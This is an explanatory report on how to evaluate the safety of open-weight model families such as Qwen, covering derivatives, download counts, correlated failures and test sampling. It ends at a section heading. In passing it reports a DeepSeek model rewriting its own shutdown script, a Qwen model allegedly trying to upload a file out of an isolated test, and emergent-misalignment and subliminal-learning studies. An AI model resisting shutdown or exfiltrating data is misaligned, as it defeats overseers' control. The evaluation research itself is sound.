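# Safety evaluation of widely used open-weight model families

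## What a model family is and what a safety evaluation of it must show

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The term is therefore broader than "open source" in the strict sense. *The ATOM Report*, a survey of the use of open language models, calls it the most precise of the labels in use (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

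Developers rarely publish just one model. Alibaba, for example, publishes dozens under the name Qwen. In this report, a family is all the models that one developer publishes under one name, such as Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or DeepSeek. Each set of weights is a member of the family, and members published together as one version, such as Qwen3.5, form a release. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm, or help someone else do it, and how readily. Evaluators run it on one member in one configuration. Readers then tend to apply the result to all of Qwen or Llama, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that generalization.

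### How members of one family differ

Size is the most visible difference. Developers give it as a parameter count, with B for billion and T for trillion. Qwen3.5 came in eight sizes, from 0.8B, which runs on a phone, to 397B. The largest open Qwen model has 2.4T parameters and would need about 4.8 terabytes of memory just to hold them at the usual 16 bits each.

One number is not always enough to describe a model's size. A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B gives both the total number of parameters, 2.4 trillion, and the number active for any one token, 95 billion. According to Qwen, the model has 512 experts, and each token passes through ten chosen by the router and one that always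 runs. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token requires. Lambert and Brand sort models by the total, which puts DeepSeek-R1 (671B total, 37B active) in their largest class.

A model's name can understate even its total parameter count. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters for Qwen4-35B-A3B. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the "35B" leaves out roughly 20 billion parameters, which are mostly in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Anyone who plots a safety score against model size has to decide which of these numbers to use.

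Members also differ in how far their training went. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. A model's safeguards are whatever makes it refuse or avoid harmful requests. In an open-weight model, they are mostly refusals learned in this later training, so a base model has few of them. Alibaba often publishes both kinds together. Its Qwen family, for example, includes the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next in a tuned version, a base version and two further versions in formats that need fewer computing resources.

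Many recent models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users can set how much a model reasons, but the options vary within a family. Qwen4-35B-A3B has four levels and lets users switch reasoning off. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has three levels and always reasons. Qwen3.8-Max, the version Alibaba hosts, is based on the same model, but unlike the download it accepts images and can answer without reasoning. An evaluator who tests Qwen3.8-Max has therefore not tested the model that people download. The benchmark scores that Qwen publishes beside the download are labelled with the hosted version's name.

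Besides its general models, Qwen lists specialised models for coding, mathematics, images, speech and combinations of these. If a model reads images, an attacker can also put a harmful request inside a picture. The models that users connect to a command line are often coding models. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 release alone.

### The current Qwen releases

Between February and December 2026, Alibaba published open weights under four version numbers. Its largest models have alternated between closed and open. Qwen3.7-Max was proprietary, according to Releasebot's *Qwen Release Notes*, a compilation of the company's announcements. Alibaba released the weights of its successor in August, the first time it had opened a Max model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept its new flagship closed in November. The first open Qwen4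 weights followed on 4 December, under a licence that allows modification and commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Faisal reports that more open Qwen4 models are on the way.

| Date (2026) | Release | Main general-purpose models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | Open |
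| April | Qwen3.6 | 27B, 35B-A3B | Open |
| May | Qwen3.7 | Max | Closed |
| August | Qwen3.8 | 27B, 2.4T-A95B, Flash-Next (125B, 6B active) | Open |
| November | Qwen4 | Max | Closed |
| December | Qwen4 | 35B-A3B | Open |

The open entries up to mid-August come from Qwen's own dated list. Constantin (2026) noted in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that Flash-Next has a Qwen3.8 name but the new architecture of Qwen4. Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to which models have similar architectures.

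### Derivatives

Once weights are public, other people change them. A derivative is a model made by altering a member of the family, and there are five common kinds.

- A fine-tune is a member that someone has trained further on new data, for instance to make it better at legal drafting.
- An adapter does a similar job with a small file of extra parameters, which the user loads on top of the unchanged member. LoRA is the usual method.
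- A quantised copy stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, say 4 bits each where the original used 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging fine-tunes of the same member, with no further training.
- A distilled model is a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek made its DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models by fine-tuning Qwen members on text that its own R1 model had written.

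The distilled models' architecture and starting weights came from Alibaba, and much of their later behaviour came from DeepSeek, so testing either parent model does not establish how the distilled models behave.

Alibaba publishes some 8-bit quantised copies of its own models, and these count as both family members and derivatives. Outsiders make many more quantised copies. The chip company NVIDIA released *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), a compressed version of the largest Qwen3.8 model, about two weeks after the original. Unsloth, a firm that makes tools for running and training models, put *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a set of quantised copies of a Qwen4 model, online on the day of release. Unsloth says that a 3-bit version runs on a machine with 18 gigabytes of memory.

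Nobody has a complete register of model derivatives. The World Internet Conference (2025), an international body based in Beijing, put the number of derivatives of Alibaba's models above 170,000 in November 2025. Such counts depend on what the counter includes. Lambert and Brand, for example, rely on a tag that names a model's parent on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and leave out copies merely repackaged for local use.

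### What safety evaluations measure

Different "safety evaluations" can test quite different properties, and much confusion comes from treating a score for one property as a score for another.

Dangerous capability is a model's ability to give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack, if it does not refuse. To measure it, an evaluator might give the model software with a known flaw in a sealed environment and record whether it produces a working attack. If the model refuses, the test does not show whether it could have produced one.

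An evaluation of safeguard strength tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 harmful requests, each disguised as a scene in a novel, and the model gives the harmful response to 30 of them. The attack success rate, meaning the share of adversarial test prompts that succeed, is 15%. This rate depends on the disguise as much as on the model.

Unprompted behaviour is harmful conduct that nobody asked for. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This is weak evidence about the model, because Cohere competes with Alibaba and one reported event can't show how often the model does this. But it illustrates a kind of behaviour that a list of harmful requests would not reveal.

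These properties can vary independently. A 0.6B model may answer every harmful question but so poorly that the answers are useless to an attacker, while a very large model may have a great deal of dangerous knowledge and refuse every harmful question. The second case is more worrying when the weights are open than when the model runs on a company's server, because users can tamper with the model, which means altering its weights or internal state to remove its safeguards. The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A model with a strong refusal score and a wide safety gap is safe only if nobody tampers with it.

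Developers work on these properties separately too. Alibaba said it had removed training data aimed at improving attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, which affects capability, and had added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek distinguished a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the following day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so its standing is unclear.

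### From one tested model to a family

An evaluation's result applies to one set of weights, run with one prompt format and one group of settings. The prompt format includes the markers that separate the user's words from the model's and any standing instructions that come before the conversation. The settings include temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its largest Qwen3.8 model and warns that setting a high penalty on repetition can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. When a model acts as an agent, the result also depends on the software that lets it use tools. Qwen ran two such programs for one coding benchmark and reported the higher score.

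The same model can produce very different safety results depending on the software around it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Such guardrails are filters that run on the company's servers and do not come with the download, so the 40% figure applies to someone who runs the weights at home. DeepSeek's policy therefore called for any model intended for open release to be tested without guardrails.

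No evaluator can test everything. Testing the 66 Qwen3 models with three sets of standing instructions at two temperatures would take 396 evaluations, not counting derivatives. Any claim about a family is therefore an inference from tested models to untested ones. A result carries over when it also holds for a model other than the one tested, and claims about a family's safety rely on three inferences of this kind.

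One inference is from a tested model to larger or smaller models in the same release. It is somewhat plausible because models in a release often share training data and methods, but outsiders usually cannot check how much they share. For example, a reader might conclude from Alibaba's announcement that it had removed attack data for Qwen4-Max that the downloadable Qwen4-35B-A3B received the same treatment.

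Another runs from a member to its derivatives. The evaluator knows exactly which model a derivative started from but may know nothing about how it was changed afterwards. Even changes made without hostile intent can make a model less safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to bring out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe as published.

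The remaining inference is from one release to the next. Qwen3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 each had new training, so their shared basic architecture is not enough reason to reuse old results. Qwen4 changes the architecture as well.

### Why errors last

When an evaluation of a hosted model turns out to be wrong, the developer can still replace the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can remove a model's files from its own page, but it can't reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

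An old version can stay in use after the developer publishes a better one. In July 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page still offered every main release back to the first, alongside Qwen3.6. Products built on an older member keep running on it until their owners replace it, and a derivative keeps any weaknesses its maker did not train away. Nobody can watch for misuse from a central point or warn the people affected, since the developer does not know who they are. If an evaluator passes a member that should have failed, a later correction can change what people download next, but not the copies already in use.

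## How widely the main families are used and what that does to the risk

A mistake in a safety evaluation matters more when more people rely on the model, so an evaluator needs some idea of how many do. Nobody can count them directly, because people who download weights don't have to register, pay or report back. The evidence is download counts, counts of derivative models and a few accounts from companies. Most of it puts Qwen well ahead of every other open-weight family, but the size of its lead varies by source.

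### What the download counts measure

The ATOM report has the most carefully explained count for language models. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 models that produce text, leaving out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Their main measure is downloads from Hugging Face, which counts any request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures up to July 2025, and they removed abnormal spikes. Since then, their own software has recorded each model's total daily.

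Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads since late 2023 in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. In February 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined total of the next eight developers. Qwen3.5 came out that month, which may exaggerate the gap, but Qwen also had more downloads than eight rivals combined in December 2025.

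Qwen's lead is even larger in new derivatives. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Spam distorts some months despite this filter, but a derivative is still better evidence of use than a download because someone has at least worked with the model.

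These totals are mostly downloads of small models. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models under 10B parameters. In February, six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B were downloaded about as often as all models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Among models above 250B, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. By late May, the most downloaded Qwen model, a 2B model that accepts images as input, had 206.8 million downloads, while the largest Qwen3.5 model had 3.8 million.

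Measuring use by tokens processed instead of downloads changes the ranking. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosted models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model tokens in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. Llama, second in downloads, had none. But OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten busiest open models, so the data undercount a developer like Alibaba, whose users are spread over dozens of models.

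### Why published totals disagree

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the period as the previous six months. Hugging Face had just published its summer report on open models, which put Qwen at 2,045 million downloads for the year so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba's figure is 47% higher, but it could be right, because Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and Hugging Face can't count downloads there. Either figure puts Alibaba ahead of Google and Meta, for which Rai reports 418 million and 227 million downloads in 2026, both from Hugging Face.

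Hugging Face's total is also more than twice the ATOM report's count of Qwen downloads, even though the ATOM count covers more than two years. Rapid growth accounts for part of the difference. Definitions probably account for much of the rest, since Lambert and Brand track a chosen list of text models and filtered the older data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models of all kinds and reports 2.2 billion downloads for the five years to August 2025, barely more than Hugging Face attributes to Qwen alone in seven months. It is safer to compare families within one report than to compare a family's figures across reports.

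Counts of Qwen derivatives vary for similar reasons. Hugging Face (2026) gave two figures in its spring report, one for models built on Qwen and a much larger one for every model with a Qwen tag. The exact August figure comes from the summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. Reynolds (2026) published the fall edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November, and *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, took its figure from that edition.

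| Date | Who counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | World Internet Conference | over 170,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face, models built on Qwen | over 113,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face, all models tagged Qwen | over 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba, reported by Rai | over 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | over 170,000 |

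Hugging Face's narrower figures are consistent with each other. The summer report gives a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which would raise the count from 151,448 to more than 170,000 in about four months. Alibaba's total is about twice Hugging Face's from the same month. It may include anything tagged Qwen, or models on other sites, but how Alibaba counts derivatives is unknown. By the narrower count, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama.

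The sources also seem to disagree about model size. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the summer report, puts models under 1B parameters at 83% of all-time downloads and models over 100B at 1%. theCUBE Research adds that these figures cover only models whose pages declare a parameter count. The share for small models is so high because Hugging Face counts downloads of every kind of model. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which cannot answer any question, harmful or not, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. For safety purposes, the ATOM report's figure of about 75% under 10B is more useful.

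Even an accurate download count would not show how many people use a model. Suppose a software company runs an automated test that downloads a 0.6B model every night for a year, but no customer uses the model. A second company downloads a 27B model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers. The first company would account for 365 times as many downloads as the second. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models.

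Downloads show which models people keep using. According to 华尔街见闻, none of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and 13 date from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 models with the most likes, which users mostly give in the weeks after a release. An evaluator who follows the news will therefore tend to test models that most users haven't adopted yet.

### Companies and start-ups

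The most detailed evidence on companies comes from a joint report on Chinese open-weight models that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from three companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they learned.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food-delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese "model families" that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool,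 built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

Only the Airbnb case involves Qwen by name. DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers, so its 25 "families" are probably closer to what others would call releases.

The joint report is also a political document. Two Republican chairmen wrote it, and the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The chairmen had reached much of their conclusion before they saw the evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes the April letter to Airbnb that opened the inquiry, in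 which they wrote that American firms were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that part of the evidence is classified. The committees call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases can't show how common such use is.

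The companies' descriptions of their own systems are more credible than the committees' framing, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its reliance on Chinese models to hostile investigators. These descriptions also support the committees' first finding, that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in sales figures.

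A more popular statistic, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models, misstates an estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 *The Economist* quoted him as saying that a start-up that pitched to his firm and built on open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. He later explained that only 20 to 30% of start-ups used open models, which would put the share of all start-ups using Chinese models at 16 to 24%. The estimate is one investor's impression of the companies that approach his firm, and it covers all Chinese models, not just Qwen.

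### What a shared flaw does to the number of failures

Suppose 100 products each have a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, such as a phrase that makes the model reveal other customers' data. The expected number of flawed products is 100 × 0.02 = 2, whether the products use 100 unrelated models or all use the same one, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

The spread around that average does depend on it. Let *N* be the number of products, *p* the chance that any one of them is flawed, and *r* the correlation between the flaws of any two products. If *r* is 0, a flaw in one product tells you nothing about the others. If *r* is 1, either all the products have the flaw or none does. Each product contributes *p*(1−*p*) to the variance of the total, and each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs contributes *r* times as much. Adding these up gives

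Variance = *Np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*N*−1)*r*]

With *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.02, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 196 | 14 |

If 100 products each have a 2% chance of failing and their flaws are independent, ten or more fail together about once in 29,000 cases. If they fully share the flaw, all 100 fail together 2% of the time and none fail otherwise. Even a correlation of 0.01 between products roughly doubles the variance in the number of failures, because there are so many pairs of products.

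A customer who uses one product faces a 2% risk whether or not other products share its model. Sharing matters to anyone who has to deal with many failures at once, such as a regulator or a security team, and to customers who keep a second product as a backup. If the two products' flaws are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.04%. If the flaws come from a shared model, the probability is 2%, fifty times as high, and the customer may not know that the products have a model in common. Anyone who bought Composer 2 as a backup for a product built on Moonshot's model would have been in this position.

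How much damage wide use can do depends on whether a flaw is shared across a family or confined to one member. Suppose 69 of the 100 products use Qwen, taking the February figure for new derivatives as a stand-in for market share, and the other 31 fail independently. If all Qwen members share the flaw, the variance in the number of failures is about 94. If the 69 products are spread evenly over ten members whose flaws are unrelated, it is about 10. Evaluators therefore have to test whether flaws carry over between members.

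### Monoculture in theory and in measurement

Economists and computer scientists call this kind of reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when no system fails. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other evaluator's, or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

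A firm that looks only at its own hire should use the algorithm. But if two firms both use it, the second to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent human evaluator, the second firm would usually get that evaluator's first choice, and the evaluator's judgement would add information that the shared ranking lacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which the algorithm is each firm's best option whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used human evaluators.

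The analogy with model choice is loose, since two companies that build on Qwen aren't competing for a single stock of good answers. But the incentive is the same. A company that picks the best cheap model has no reason to consider how its choice makes everyone else's failures more correlated.

Switching some companies to another family would help only if the other family failed in different ways. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a task in which models rated job applicants' résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer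 or an architecture, and also between larger and more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

That last result weakens the case for reducing risk by using a diversity of models, at least among the strongest ones. Their errors probably overlap because developers train on much the same internet text, and increasingly on text that other models wrote. But Kim and colleagues measured exam answers and résumé ratings, and safety failures may be more or less correlated than factual errors. Their 60% is also how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula above.

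The risk from sharing a model also depends on how people adapt it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems built from common parts tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably increased this tendency, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how it was adapted. Two products built on the same Qwen model may therefore fail quite differently if one company has fine-tuned it extensively and the other has only written a prompt.

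### When researchers rely on one family

Much of what researchers believe about language models comes from experiments on a few open ones. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one. Many experiments require access to the weights, and Qwen offers permissive licences and a full range of sizes. Researchers may therefore mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a property of language models in general.

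Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a popular way of improving mathematical reasoning. A model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes rewarded kinds of output more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with useless ones and measured the percentage of problems their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved on MATH-500, a standard test. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

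The same useless rewards mostly failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit of the Qwen model that Llama lacked. Qwen often works through a problem by writing Python code without running it. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and the answers with code were more often right. The training had therefore brought out an ability that Qwen already had. Random rewards could strengthen the habit because the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that favours whatever the model already tends to do.

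*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) suggests that useless rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 by helping it recall problems it had seen in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test that its training data could not have contained, it scored zero. When the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

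The two explanations could both be true, and either is enough to undermine a general conclusion. Researchers who had tested a new training method only on Qwen2.5 might have credited the method with gains that almost any reward would have produced. The problem is not specific to mathematics, since a technique that makes a model refuse more harmful requests could also work because of something in Qwen's pretraining. Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers check their results on several families.

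Some findings do pass that check. Betley et al. (2025, *Emergent Misalignment*) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. They sometimes answered open questions by praising dictators or saying that AI should enslave humans. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o, but the effect was much weaker.

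To study emergent misalignment, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built a set of open models that showed it clearly, mainly from Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned these models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, instead of the insecure code used in the original research. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent in 99% of answers, and the effect appeared in a model with only 0.5B parameters. They also found it in Llama and Gemma models. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment is not peculiar to Qwen, but weaker evidence of how strong it will be in an untested model, because the rates varied between models and training sets. When *Nature* published the original research in January 2026, the highest rate had risen to about half of answers, in a newer OpenAI model.

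A third line of research concerns a risk that comes from sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They filtered these so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful traits spread in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers, even though the filter had also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

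The transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on those based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the result. If a student and teacher begin with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, then training the student on any of the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher and generally moves it closer.

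Developers often train one derivative on another's outputs, and the more derivatives a member has, the more likely it is that both models started from it. A trait can then spread from one to the other in a way that filtering the training text would not catch. This again depends on the models sharing a starting member, not just a family. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B share a name and much of their training but have different weights. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models should also be safe from this route, since their teacher, R1, started from different weights, but they could still have picked up anything visible in R1's text.

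The effect also seems fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Ordinary data preparation might therefore prevent many cases by accident.

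### What a common base makes easier

When products share a model, a flaw can affect them all, but it takes fewer tests to find. In the earlier example of 100 products with a 2% chance of a flaw, suppose a test catches the flaw 80% of the time and any flaw found is fixed. If all the products share one model, one test cuts the expected number of failures from 2 to 0.4, whereas 100 unrelated models would need 100 tests for the same reduction. But if the test of the shared model misses a flaw, every product is affected, so there is still a 0.4% chance that all 100 fail despite a favourable evaluation.

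The calculation also assumes that every company hears about the result and replaces or retrains its own copy of the model.

Popular models also attract more scrutiny. Outsiders discovered the oddities of Qwen2.5-Math because so many researchers were using it, and a similar oddity in an obscure model might never have been noticed. But the scrutiny is uneven across versions. Most of the experiments described above used Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in September 2024, and by December 2026 the company was publishing Qwen4. Studying one model in a family improves knowledge of another only to the extent that the findings carry over.

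The download totals are less alarming because small models make up a large share of them. A 0.6B model that test software downloads every night adds a lot to Qwen's lead but almost nothing to the risk of a serious cyberattack. Small models can still cause harm in ordinary products, for example by giving a customer wrong advice or leaking private data. For these failures, the number of people served is a reasonable guide to the total harm.

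A model's popularity is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one copy and will choose the most capable model they can run, however few other people use it. The foreword to the joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek has a small fraction of Qwen's downloads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, as the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. Zhipu has a far smaller following than Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

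## Choosing which models to test

### Making an inventory

An evaluator needs a list of a family's models to draw a sensible sample from it. Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The company sorts them on Hugging Face into collections by release or purpose. Lambert and Brand's public list of about 1,500 models is a good starting point for text models.

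The inventory needs one row for each set of weights. Useful columns are the repository name, file version, release, total and active parameters, training type, precision, parent model, recent downloads and any published capability scores. The file version matters because an owner can replace the weights without changing the name. The evaluator should set and report a date for the inventory, because lists go out of date quickly. A copy of Qwen's *Collections* page from December 2026 lists an 8-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B that was 27 minutes old.

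According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, owners can rename a repository, transfer it to an organisation or make it private, and other visitors to a private repository get a "not found" error. The site redirects a renamed repository's old address to the new one, according to a reply to Wang's forum question *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?* An inventory that compares names as plain text can therefore list one model twice. A model that goes private drops out of the inventory even though it remains in use.

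### Twenty tests for 216 combinations

Suppose a family has four releases, each in six sizes: 1B, 4B, 9B, 30B, 120B and 400B. Every size comes as a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a coding model, and each of these comes at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter. There are then 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations, but the budget covers only 20 full evaluations. Real families have gaps (Qwen3.6 had only two open sizes), so an evaluator would first exclude the combinations that don't exist.

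Twenty tests can describe the family only if the evaluator assumes something about the other 196 combinations. The simplest assumption is that effects add up. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, would then change the attack success rate by the same amount at every size and in every release. Thirteen numbers would then describe the whole family: a starting value, five differences between sizes, three between releases, two between training types and two between precisions. But quantisation might damage small models more than large ones. Allowing every pair of properties to interact like this adds 51 numbers, too many to estimate from 20 tests.

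One option is to test each size, release, training type and precision about equally often. This gives the most precise estimates if their effects are additive. But it would put about 13 of the 20 tests on base and coding models, and only three or four on the largest size, where misuse could do the most harm.

It is safer to pick one reference model and change one property at a time, because each comparison then measures the effect of that property on the reference model, whether or not the effects of different properties are additive. The instruction-tuned 9B model from the newest release, at 16-bit precision, is a reasonable reference. Models of 7B to 9B account for about a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and testing them repeatedly takes little compute.

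| Tests | Size | Release | Training type | Precision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All six | Newest | Instruction-tuned | 16-bit | Change with size, including the most capable model |
| 3 | 9B | Three older ones | Instruction-tuned | 16-bit | Change between releases |
| 2 | 1B, 400B | Second newest | Instruction-tuned | 16-bit | Whether the size pattern recurs |
| 4 | 9B, 400B | Newest | Base, coding | 16-bit | Effect of training type |
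| 2 | 9B, 400B | Newest | Instruction-tuned | 4-bit | Effect of quantisation |
| 1 | 4B | Second newest | Instruction-tuned | 4-bit | The most used combination, if download figures point to it |
| 2 | Random | Random | Random | Random | Check on predictions |

The plan leaves out 8-bit copies of the reference model because 8 bits lies between the two precisions it covers. If the 4-bit copy behaves like the original, the 8-bit copy probably does too. If the 4-bit copy behaves differently, the 8-bit copy should be tested next.

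The last two tests are drawn at random from the 198 combinations not covered by the first 18. Before running them, the evaluator uses the first 18 results to predict the outcomes and writes the predictions down. A badly wrong prediction shows that the effects don't simply add up, but two correct ones are only weak evidence that they do. Suppose a flaw affects every 4-bit coding model and no others. There are 24 such models, none of them among the first 18 tests, and two random draws would include at least one only 23% of the time.

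### What each selection rule can answer

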